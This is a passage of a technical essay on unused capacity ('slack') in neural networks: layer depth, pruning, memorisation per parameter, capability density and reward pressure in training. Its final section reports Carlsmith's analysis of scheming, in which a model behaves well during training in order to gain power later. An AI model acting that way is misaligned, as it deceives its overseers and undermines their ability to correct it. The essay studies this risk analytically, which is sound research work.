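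To find out what extra layers add, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map (each output is a weighted sum of the inputs) to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of them should have had no good match in the smaller model. Csordás and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the deeper model does the same computation in smaller steps.

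That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The pattern of best matches shows that the two models do things in a similar order, but not that the matches are complete. The larger model could compute something new at every depth, and the maps would miss it. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

### Three measures of effective depth

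Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these observations into numbers for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer at which additions to the stream change from cancelling to reinforcing;
- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum;
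- the layer at which the top five tokens of the logit lens and the final prediction first overlap by more than 30%.

They also compared the base models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. The table below gives the effective depth on school maths as a percentage of the model's layers, with the base model first in each cell and the reasoning model second.

| Size | Layers | Cancelling to reinforcing | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
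|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61 / 61 | 82 / 7 | 86 / 86 |
| 7B | 28 | 43 / 61 | 86 / 89 | 89 / 93 |
| 14B | 48 | 65 / 65 | 85 / 83 | 96 / 94 |
| 32B | 64 | 73 / 67 | 91 / 88 | 94 / 92 |

The measures give different estimates of how many layers are left over. In the 32B base model, 17 of the 64 layers come after the effective depth by the first measure, but only four by the last. Across all the models and tasks in the study, the effective depth is 43% to 75% of the layers by the first measure and 86% to 97% by the last. The claim that language models barely use half their layers therefore depends on the measure.

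The 7% for the smallest reasoning model is almost certainly an artefact, since the same measure gave 75% and 89% for this model on two other sets of questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, particularly the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable. The logit lens can also place the effective depth too late, because earlier layers may represent a prediction in a form that the model's final step can't read. A variant called the tuned lens reduces this problem by training a separate readout for each layer.

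Hu and colleagues conclude that the effective share of layers stays about the same as models grow. This roughly holds for the first measure, despite the unusual 43%. Measured by top-five overlap, however, larger models use a larger share of their layers.

The comparison between base and reasoning models is more consistent. Apart from the artefact, the reasoning models have no clear advantage in effective depth on any measure. They seem to give better answers because they write more tokens, not because they compute more deeply at each one. The reasoning models all learned by distillation from the larger DeepSeek-R1, so the result may not apply to models that learned to reason through their own extensive reinforcement learning.

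Effective depth also changed little across everyday sentence completion, school maths and competition maths. But most tokens in the solution to a hard problem are easy to predict, so averaging over tokens could hide a few that need more depth.

### Studies that find the slack elsewhere

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) reports in an appendix that the easiest layers to remove from two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, were the shallow ones after the first few. Chen and Wei removed one layer at a time and measured perplexity on web text. Removing one of the first few layers raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, the increase was larger for deeper ones. If the late layers mostly refined a prediction, they should have been the easiest to remove.

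Much of this conflict comes from what the two studies measured. Perplexity depends only on how well the model predicts the current token, which is what late layers work on. The experiment with future tokens leaves out that contribution. When an early layer is missing, the dozens of layers after it may also compensate. Some disagreement remains, because Csordás and colleagues found late layers only about as important for the current prediction as earlier ones. However, they measured the largest change in the probabilities on a few maths problems, while perplexity averages over ordinary text.

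Early layers are also redundant in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that starts with masked text and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compares it with Llama-3.1-8B, which has almost the same architecture. In LLaDA, the residual stream stays nearly the same over more than 15 early layers, as measured by cosine similarity. In Llama, the early layers are distinct and the later ones are more alike.

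Part of LLaDA's similarity comes from a single number in the stream that is far larger than the rest. Such a number can make cosine similarity high even when the other numbers differ. For example, the lists (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, but without the first number their similarity is zero. Conzelmann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the large number. LLaDA's layers were still more alike than Llama's, though the gap was smaller.

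They then deleted half of each model's weights, taking somewhat more from either the early or the late layers. LLaDA did 8.4 percentage points better when more was taken from the early layers than when more was taken from the late ones, while Llama did 8.4 points worse. This is better evidence than the similarities because it measures what the models can still do. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, and to test this they also trained two small models that differed only in that objective.

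However, diffusion training doesn't always move the slack to the early layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) ran the skipping experiment on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models process chains of amino acids instead of words. Late layers had little effect on later computation in nearly all the families, including two trained by diffusion. The models that don't work from left to right also had a second region of weak layers near the start.

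The main exception was ESM3, which learned from protein structures as well as sequences. Skipping its earliest layers had the least effect. Its representations of a protein's sequence and structure are very similar through the first 60% of its layers, then diverge. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of data into a common form. If so, those layers are useful even though skipping them has little effect.

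Early layers are again the most dispensable in transformers that reconstruct camera positions and three-dimensional scenes from photographs. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) deleted each possible block of consecutive layers in three such models, 3,018 deletions in all. They found a broad removable region near the start and a narrower one near the end. Deletions that included the layers in between did more harm. They contrast this stable pattern with a 2026 study of language models by Kim and colleagues, in which the layers that appear redundant depend on the calibration objective, the criterion used to choose which layers to remove.

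In these comparisons, the position of the removable layers varies with the type of model, its training and the measure of damage, so late layers aren't always slack.

### Removing layers and retraining

All the experiments so far damage a trained model and test it without retraining. As with pruned weights, retraining can reveal much more slack.

The most extreme example comes from robot control. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they usually contain a large pre-trained language model. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-Then-Recovery*, removed language layers from several of these models and then trained what was left on the robot tasks. With only one of its 18 language layers left, the model π0.5 completed 91.0% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, compared with 91.7% for the full model.

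This result has three caveats. Both models were trained with the same total computation, so the smaller one, which needed less computation per step, trained for more steps. With the same number of steps, it reached only 88.7%. Removing a language layer from π0.5 leaves some of that layer's weights in place, because the part of the model that controls movement still uses them. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the lighting, the camera and the robot's starting position, the model with one language layer scored 68.0%, compared with 81.4% for the full model.

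The instructions in these benchmarks are short, such as "pick up the red cup", so it is not surprising that a robot can follow them without a deep language model. But on LIBERO-Plus, the reduced models also did worse when things other than the instructions changed. For most of them, the largest drop came when the robot arm started in a different position. The removed layers had evidently helped the robot cope with unfamiliar situations, which the standard test hardly measures.

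Retraining was essential to the result. Sun and colleagues trained another model on the tasks, then removed eight of its language layers without retraining it. Its success rate fell from 98% to 18%. When they instead removed 16 layers before training, the model reached 100% on the same tasks.

Speech recognition gives a more typical estimate. In *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) removed layers from language models that turn processed sound into text, allowing the error rate to rise by up to a quarter of its original value. With brief retraining around the cut, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters needed only about 64% of their layers on average, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion needed 86%. Without retraining, errors often rose by more than half.

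Moumen and colleagues also found that the same layers were removable whether the model received text or speech, and that removing the layers chosen for speech recognition worked equally well for translation. The slack therefore seems to come from the original language model rather than the new task. It was mostly in the deeper layers, but not the last ones. They selected blocks of layers whose input and output were similar, and did not test every possible block.

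### Where the normalisation sits

The most common explanation for weak late layers is a detail of the architecture. Transformers contain normalisation steps, which rescale a token's list of numbers to a standard size. The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm:

new stream = Norm(stream + layer(stream))

Modern language models mostly use pre-norm, which normalises only the copy of the stream that the layer reads:

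new stream = stream + layer(Norm(stream))

In a pre-norm model, nothing scales the residual stream back down, so it grows as the layers add to it. If every addition has a length of 1 and points in an unrelated direction, the stream has a length of about 5 after 25 additions, and the next addition changes it by a fifth. After 100 additions, its length is about 10, and the next one changes it by only a tenth. Later layers could make up for this by learning larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages that.

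This explains why late layers might have less influence, but it predicts a gradual decline. Llama's contributions are steady through the first half of the model and then drop sharply, so something else must be involved.

Post-norm keeps the stream at the same size, but deep post-norm models are hard to train. Each ordinary layer has two sublayers, one for attention and one for its neurons. According to Chen and Wei, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about √2 at every sublayer on its way back to the early layers, so after 64 sublayers it is about four billion times smaller. Pre-norm avoids this because the gradient can travel back along the stream without passing through any normalisation.

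Chen and Wei propose a version of post-norm called KEEL, which multiplies the stream by the number of sublayers, L, before each addition:

new stream = Norm(L × stream + layer(Norm(stream)))

The gradient now shrinks by a factor of only √(L² + 1)/L per sublayer, so with 64 sublayers, more than 99% of it reaches the bottom. Pre-norm and KEEL models of different depths were trained on 250 billion tokens and compared by their average scores on 14 benchmarks.

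| Sublayers | Pre-norm | KEEL |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 128 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| 512 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| 1,024 | 57.9 | 60.9 |

In a more informative comparison, all the models had 3 billion parameters. A pre-norm model with 512 narrow sublayers scored 52.3 and one with 128 wide sublayers scored 52.2, so the extra depth brought almost no overall benefit. A KEEL model with 512 narrow sublayers scored 55.5. KEEL also tolerates higher learning rates, which could account for part of its advantage, but it still scored 1.0 to 3.3 points higher when both kinds of model used the same rate. KEEL's own developers reported these results, and they say it needs a lot of training data to be effective.

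The change also reduced compute slack directly, since removing a shallow layer did more damage in KEEL than in the pre-norm model. This only partly supports the usual theory, which is that pre-norm makes deep layers weak, because in Chen and Wei's removal tests the shallow layers were more dispensable under both designs. The placement of normalisation clearly affects the amount of slack, but the theory doesn't correctly predict which layers have it.

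Csordás and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic. Unlike the large pre-trained models, these used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same weights at every layer, which may make it easier to apply one skill at several depths. Models also used more of their layers when trained to predict only the answer, not the question. Questions are mostly unpredictable, so a model that has to predict them may use layers to estimate probabilities. Csordás and colleagues examined only four examples by hand, but the results suggest that some of the compute slack in language models comes from their design and training task and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent.

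### Self-repair

When an earlier part of a network is missing, later parts sometimes change what they do and make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it breaks the assumption behind skipping experiments that the rest of the model works as it did before.

Suppose layer 30 adds 2 to the score for the right answer. Layer 35 adds only 0.5 when the score is already high, but 2 when layer 30 is missing. The total is 2.5 in the intact model and 2 without layer 30, so skipping layer 30 lowers the score by only 0.5, even though that layer normally contributes 2. Skipping only layer 35 also lowers the score by 0.5, but skipping both lowers it by 2.5, far more than the sum of the separate losses.

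In 2023, McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers in a language model and found that later layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. It occurred even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be expected to encourage backups. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between texts, and sometimes overcompensated.

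Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that compensate for the removal of an attention head. Some neurons normally counteract the head's output, and do so less when the head is gone. The final normalisation can also compensate, even if no layer reacts. For example, suppose a stream has two components, 6 and 8, that both favour the right answer. Its length is 10, so normalisation turns the components into 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Without the first component, normalisation turns the 8 into 1. The total falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, so rescaling alone offsets a third of the loss.

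Self-repair makes a skipped layer look less important than it is in the intact model. This exaggerates compute slack, especially when researchers test layers one at a time and then add up those that seem dispensable. Self-repair can also make later layers look more dependent on the skipped one, because step 3 of the experiment records any change in what a later layer adds, whether that layer has lost information it needed or is compensating for the loss.

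Researchers can partly separate these effects by holding later layers at their original activity, which shows what the skipped layer contributes directly. They can also remove several layers together. In the models that reconstruct scenes from photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that deleting two separate blocks did about as much damage as the sum of deleting each alone, as long as both blocks lay in the removable regions. If one block had been a backup for the other, deleting both should have done much more damage than that sum. Repair by other layers is probably a small problem for Llama's late layers, which hardly change what they do when one of them is missing. Early layers are followed by many more layers that could compensate, so their apparent slack in Chen and Wei's tests is harder to trust.

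## How much each parameter stores, across model generations

Storage slack is the difference between the most information a model's parameters can hold and the amount they already hold. Deleting weights and skipping layers don't measure this difference; they test what a finished model can do without. Researchers have reasonable estimates of the maximum for small models, but only indirect evidence of how much models already hold, most of it from comparing older and newer models of the same size.

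### Filling a model with random data

Ordinary text is a poor test of capacity because a model that completes a sum correctly may have memorised the answer or learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed this ambiguity by training models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), and each sequence carries 704 bits, which no method can compress on average.

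The measurement has five steps:

1. Generate a dataset and calculate its total information, which is 704 bits times the number of sequences.
2. Train a model on it for a million steps.
3. Calculate how many bits a person who has the model would still need to write the dataset down. A token that the model predicts with a probability of one half costs one bit instead of 11.
4. Subtract this from the total. The difference is what the model has memorised.
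5. Repeat with larger datasets until the memorised amount stops rising. The highest amount is the model's capacity.

Models with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the amount memorised levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and a later conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. If it had trained on only 10,000 sequences, about 70% of its capacity would have been storage slack.

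The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is an average over small networks, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Individual networks ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits. The figure is also a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the parameter values that store the most. Song and Ye estimated only 0.785 bits of random data per parameter from their grokking experiments, so the number depends on the architecture and the training.

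### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people instead of random tokens, which are unlike anything people want a model to remember. Each person has a randomly chosen name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Excluding the name, these facts total about 47.6 bits per person.

Only the facts count towards the total, so predicting phrases such as "was born in" adds nothing. The employer, for example, is one of 263 possibilities, which amounts to about 8 bits. If the trained model gives the right employer a probability of one half, one bit is still missing, so only about 7 bits count.

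After 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The models had between one million and half a billion parameters. The facts about 10 million invented people, including about 4 bits for each name, come to about 516 million bits, and a model needs roughly 290 million parameters to learn nearly all of them. Depth and width made little difference to the ratio. Even attention-only transformers, which have no layers of neurons, came close to 2 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures to each fact, the figure was about 1 bit.

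Longer training probably explains part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a dataset just large enough to fill their 6.86-million-parameter model passed through it more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures. They doubt that more training would help, but going from 100 to 1,000 had already doubled the amount stored. When Morris and colleagues used datasets so large that each sequence appeared only about 500 or 250 times, one of their models had memorised only about 80% or 55% of its usual maximum, respectively, by the end of training.

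The two studies also differ in that the random-data study counts every bit a model memorises, while the biography study leaves out the wording, even if the model has memorised it. In one version of the biography experiment, each person had a single text whose sentences and order never changed. With 50 possible sentences for each of six facts and 720 possible orders, the wording carries about 43 bits per person, nearly as much as the facts. The models still stored almost 2 bits of facts per parameter. If they also memorised all the wording, they stored close to 3.6 bits per parameter in total. This is only a guess, and it can't explain the main experiment, in which the wording changed each time.

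In the main experiment, however, the models could answer direct questions about the invented people after some further training. Models mostly fail to do this when they have learned the facts in only one fixed wording. A fact that a model can use flexibly may take more capacity to store than one it has learned by rote.

### Higher precision and the 8-billion-parameter example

Storing each weight with more digits adds surprisingly little capacity. The table shows the bits of information stored per parameter at different precisions.

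| Bits used for each weight | Facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Random data (Morris and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | not tested |
| 8 | 2 | not tested |
| 16 | 2 | 3.51 |
| 32 | not tested | 3.83 |

Going from 16 to 32 bits doubles the memory the weights use but raised the capacity for random data by only 9%. Going from 16 to 8 bits caused no measurable loss. The drop at 4 bits appeared in models that were rounded after training, so it may reflect damage from the rounding more than a limit on what a model trained at 4 bits could hold.

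At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store at most about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Training apparently can't fill the other 12.4 gigabytes, so they don't count as storage slack. About 8 of those gigabytes are parameter slack, if rounding to 8 bits is as harmless in large models as it was in the small ones. The remaining 4.4 gigabytes seem to be needed to hold the information already stored, though they can't hold any more. These estimates assume that the 3.6-bit figure, measured on networks of up to 20 million parameters, still applies at 400 times that size.

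Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. This is nearly 2,000 times the model's estimated capacity. Even if the model used all its capacity to memorise text, it could store less than 0.002 bits per token. Capacity in such a model should be scarce, so the view that optimisation removes waste predicts little storage slack.

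Experiments on real text fit this prediction. Small models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on more data than that, they memorised less and got better at predicting unseen text. Morris and colleagues link this change to grokking. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. But the experiments don't measure how much of its capacity a large model uses. Much of what such a model stores is general patterns, which the random data excludes by design.

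### Superposition

Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A feature is anything a network represents by a direction in its activity, such as a text being in French. In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own dimension, so a residual stream with 4,096 numbers could represent 4,096 features.

A two-dimensional example shows how a network can exceed this limit. Three features, A, B and C, point in directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activity extends in that feature's direction and sets negative values to zero.

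| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5, so 0 | −0.5, so 0 |
| B | −0.5, so 0 | 1 | −0.5, so 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, so 0 |

The network reads all three features perfectly as long as only one is active. When two are active, they interfere and both appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, as is the case for most specific topics in a text.

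Storing features in overlapping directions works much better with more dimensions. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. A network with that many dimensions can therefore store far more than 4,096 features, each interfering only slightly with the others. The squared overlap is about 1/d, so doubling the number of dimensions halves it. If this interference causes most of a model's errors, those errors should shrink smoothly as the model gets wider. As the model stored more features, it would represent the rarest ones less and less reliably, with no definite point at which it is full.

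Interpretability researchers widely believe that language models use superposition. If they do, that is evidence of dense packing, because a network with spare dimensions could avoid the interference that superposition causes. But this evidence concerns the dimensions of the network's activity, and a network with no spare dimensions can still have idle neurons.

### Capability density

If models were already using their parameters fully, newer models shouldn't be able to do more with the same number. By the usual benchmarks they do a great deal more. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with capability density, which compares a model's performance per parameter with that of a reference family:

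capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. Density is this count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

1. Train a family of small reference models, here with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of data.
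2. Measure their loss on the answers to benchmark questions, and fit the formula loss = a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants.
3. Use stronger models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score.
4. Take the score of the model under study, work backwards through both curves with D set to one trillion tokens, and read off N. This is the effective number of parameters.
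5. Divide it by the model's actual number of parameters.

Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both released later, had densities of about 3. The highest density at any given time doubled about every 3.3 months.

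The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for density. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025. The two results agree well, with density growing about 12-fold a year at the preprint's rate and 11-fold at the journal's. The preprint also gives a doubling time of 95 days, or 3.1 months, because it rounds the growth rate inconsistently.

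It is less clear how much this reveals about slack, because a model can gain density just by training for longer. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth to more and better data. They compare every model with reference models trained on one trillion tokens, while the first Llama trained on 1.4 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The term b/D^β also sets a minimum loss for the reference models at one trillion tokens. A model with more training could get below that minimum, and then no reference model of any size would match it.

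### Rare facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested whether the same growth occurs for facts that a model has to store because it can't work them out. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Some ask when a little-known museum or bridge opened. Others ask for a computer scientist's research field and a paper or system connected with that person. Li sorted the questions into levels by which of six models, from small to very large, could answer them, and left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

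Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token, so experts not used for a given token still add to the knowledge the model stores. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as many facts per parameter as models with 32 experts.

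Li then added release dates, for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026:

accuracy = constant + 0.149 × log₁₀(parameters) + trend × months

If density doubled every 3.5 months on these questions, 3.5 months of progress at constant size should bring the same gain as doubling a model's size. The monthly gain would then be 0.149 × 0.301 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.0129. The measured trend was +0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. The density law implies a gain of about 15 percentage points a year at constant size, but the models gained 1.6.

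Over the study's nearly 33 months, the measured trend adds up to about 4 points, roughly what a model gains when its size doubles. The result is therefore compatible both with no change and with newer models storing twice as many rare facts per parameter, but it rules out a doubling every few months. This supports a weaker claim than Li's conclusion that factual capacity doesn't compress.

The comparison with the density law is also uneven because Xiao and colleagues tracked the best model at each date, while Li's trend describes the average model. The best scores can rise faster than the average. Li partly addresses this by fitting the same kind of trend to scores that developers had published for other tests.

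| Test | Open models | Change per month at the same size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts (Li) | 100 | +0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 30 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with more reasoning) | 25 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | +1.99 |

Scores on the two tests of plain recall are almost flat, while scores on the test that needs the most reasoning rise fastest. This is the best evidence that facts and skills have changed at different rates, although the SimpleQA result is based on only ten models, a very small sample.

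### The size of GPT-5.5

Li also used the relation in reverse, to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion.

Most of the difference came from one scoring rule. The first version gave a model one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and minus one for a wrong answer. Small models guess wrongly on most hard questions, so their average on the hard levels should have been negative. According to the paper, negative averages were left unchanged, but the code set them to zero, which made the small models look better. Because of this error, a tenfold increase in parameters appeared to add about 15 points, rather than about 28. With the error corrected, a 30-point lead implies a model about 12 times as large, instead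 of about 110 times. The two researchers also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

The relation between accuracy and the logarithm of size held after these corrections, though the fit was looser. None of the variations the two researchers tried produced a clear time trend.

Li accepted the criticism, agreed that the paper had come out too early, and recalculated the size of GPT-5.5 under other scoring rules. The results ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The revised paper doesn't penalize wrong answers and drops 89 doubtful questions. It estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it is so wide that the method is almost useless for finding the size of any particular model. Most of the range is also above the size of the largest open model used for the fit.

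Refusals also lower the size estimates, because the new scoring gives a model that declines to answer the same score as one that doesn't know. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 890 billion parameters in version 4.5 to about 240 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models.

The flat trend among the open models is probably not a rise in knowledge hidden by growing caution. The first version penalised wrong answers, which favoured cautious models, and it also found no upward trend.

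### Other explanations for the gap between skills and facts

Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed and facts can't. Better training fits the same reasoning ability into fewer parameters, but the year a bridge opened takes up the same number of bits in every model. Older models therefore plausibly had slack in their skills, but the flat trend for facts doesn't show that they stored facts without slack.

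Newer models may store no more rare facts than older ones either because they have no room or because those facts seldom appear in their training text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored half as much after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000. The opening date of a small bridge may appear only a few times in the whole training text, so a model could fail to store it even with unused room. A direct test would train an old and a new model of the same size on invented biographies until they can store no more, then measure how many biographies each stored and how much of its earlier ability it kept. If the new model had less room left, it would store fewer biographies or lose more of its earlier ability.

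The gains in skill have several possible causes besides more efficient use of the parameters.

**Contamination.** Benchmark questions and answers can end up in the training data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is one reason they studied only base models (models before fine-tuning). Memorising a leaked answer key takes very few parameters. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions with four options each, so its key contains about 28,000 bits, which would need about 14,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A small model needs somewhat more than that to recognise the questions, but contamination could still raise its density a lot. Li's questions were new, so developers could not have trained on them. That may explain part of the contrast between the two results, but measuring how much would require retesting the same models on new reasoning questions.

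Cleaner data can improve a model that has no spare capacity, because useful facts can replace useless information it would otherwise store. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts worthless text. With 100 exposures per fact, the models stored only a twentieth as many of the useful facts as they did without the worthless text. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half. Cleaning the data may even lower a model's score on obscure facts, if developers remove the pages that mention them.

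Many small models are distilled, meaning they learn from the output of larger ones, which could give them skills they would not pick up from ordinary text. The preprint by Xiao and colleagues offers weak evidence against this. Of the pruned or distilled models they examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it came from. They suspect the others had too little training after compression. It would be more relevant to compare a distilled model with one of the same size that was trained for equally long without a teacher.

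Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises their scores on difficult science questions without adding anything to the parameters. Some of the rise on GPQA Diamond therefore probably comes from more computation per question. On Li's questions, switching reasoning on raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average. Longer reasoning can't explain the whole density trend, because Xiao and colleagues tested base models with only basic prompting.

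More and better data is the best supported of these explanations, and it implies some slack in older models. If a new model with 8 billion parameters can do much more than an old one of the same size, then 8 billion parameters were always enough for those abilities. The old model either left some of its capacity unused or filled it with less useful things, and we can't tell which from capability density.

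### Forecasts for smaller models

The density law is often used to predict when a small model will match a large one. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a 7-billion-parameter model would match the benchmark scores of today's best 70-billion-parameter model in about a year. The law was fitted to models released before May 2025, but Li's table also includes later models, and their scores suggest that skills at a given size have continued to improve.

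Other measures of efficiency give very different rates. The following doubling and halving times come from the sources above and from Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, which tracks the best model that runs on a MacBook Pro.

| Measure | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|
| Price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, December 2022 to August 2024 | 2.6 months |
| Capability density, preprint | 3.3 months |
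| Capability density, journal version | 3.5 months |
| Capability density on MMLU alone, before ChatGPT | 4.7 months |
| Score of the best laptop model on a general index, over 24 months | 10.7 months |
| Rare facts per parameter, from Li's trend | 35 months (95% interval from 14 months to never) |

These rates measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Prices also fall because of better hardware, better software for running models, and competition. The laptop figure measures a score that rose from 10 to 47, and doubling a score differs from halving the model size needed to reach it. None of the rates isolates algorithmic progress in the strict sense, the gain from better methods with the same amount of computation. Capability density overstates it because it also counts the benefit of longer training.

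A forecast therefore has to specify the ability. On common tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, a model a tenth the size of today's best will probably match it within one or two years, a range that allows for some contamination and a slower trend. On rare facts, the smaller model would start about 16 points behind on Li's test and gain only one or two points a year, so it would need to look the facts up.

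Even for skills, the trend can't continue for long. After three years at the journal's rate, a model with about 56 million parameters would match today's 70-billion-parameter model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, all its knowledge of language, mathematics and programming would have to fit in 25 megabytes. Nobody knows how small a model with those skills can be, but storage capacity sets a limit that better training can't remove.

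## How hard training presses for maximum reward

Reward slack concerns a model's behaviour, whereas deleting weights, skipping layers and counting stored facts all measure resources that a model could do without. If trained models earn nearly all the reward they could, we can predict their behaviour by asking what would have scored highest. But if they fall well short of that maximum, training could have left many other kinds of behaviour in place.

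### Two firms and a gold coin

Carlsmith discusses slack while assessing the risk of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to gain power later. Several of his arguments depend on possibly quite small differences in reward between kinds of model, which matter only if training is sensitive to them. The argument that "that model would be getting less reward than it could" is a strong reason not to expect training to produce a model when slack is low, but a weak one when slack is high.

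Carlsmith compares the two regimes to two firms. One immediately fires anyone who falls behind in making profits, so the people who remain probably think about little except profit, or what their supervisors believe to be profit. At the other, employees drink martinis at lunch, work on projects barely related to the business, and need to make some money only some of the time. He admits that he can't make the distinction much more precise and that it may be misleading.

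Low slack doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended goal. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things it sees. A model that pursues anything gold collects as many coins as a model that pursues only coins, so even the strictest training could produce either. Low slack does rule out models that collect fewer coins, for example because they sometimes chase red things or spend a long time thinking first. Distinguishing the model that pursues anything gold from the one that pursues only coins requires a different situation, such as one where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a coin but earns nothing.

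Carlsmith guesses that pre-training has less slack than reinforcement learning, and that developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. He tentatively prefers less slack because it gives more confidence about what kind of model comes out. Some people accept that human graders will sometimes reward misleading answers but hope that the model will end up honest anyway. This looks like wishful thinking to Carlsmith. Slack allows a model to depart from the highest-scoring behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect honesty instead, unless honesty is somehow the simpler or more natural policy.

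### Evolution and a rival definition

Earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used "slack" to mean freedom from binding constraints, and Scott Alexander applied the idea to evolution in his 2020 essay *Studies On Slack*. Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye needs three parts, which have to evolve in order and are useless until all three are present. Each part makes the animal need 1% more food. Under perfect competition, animals with only the first part always die out. Under weaker competition, some survive long enough to have descendants with all three. Selecting less strictly can therefore produce fitter animals, although with no competition at all the eyes would never spread.

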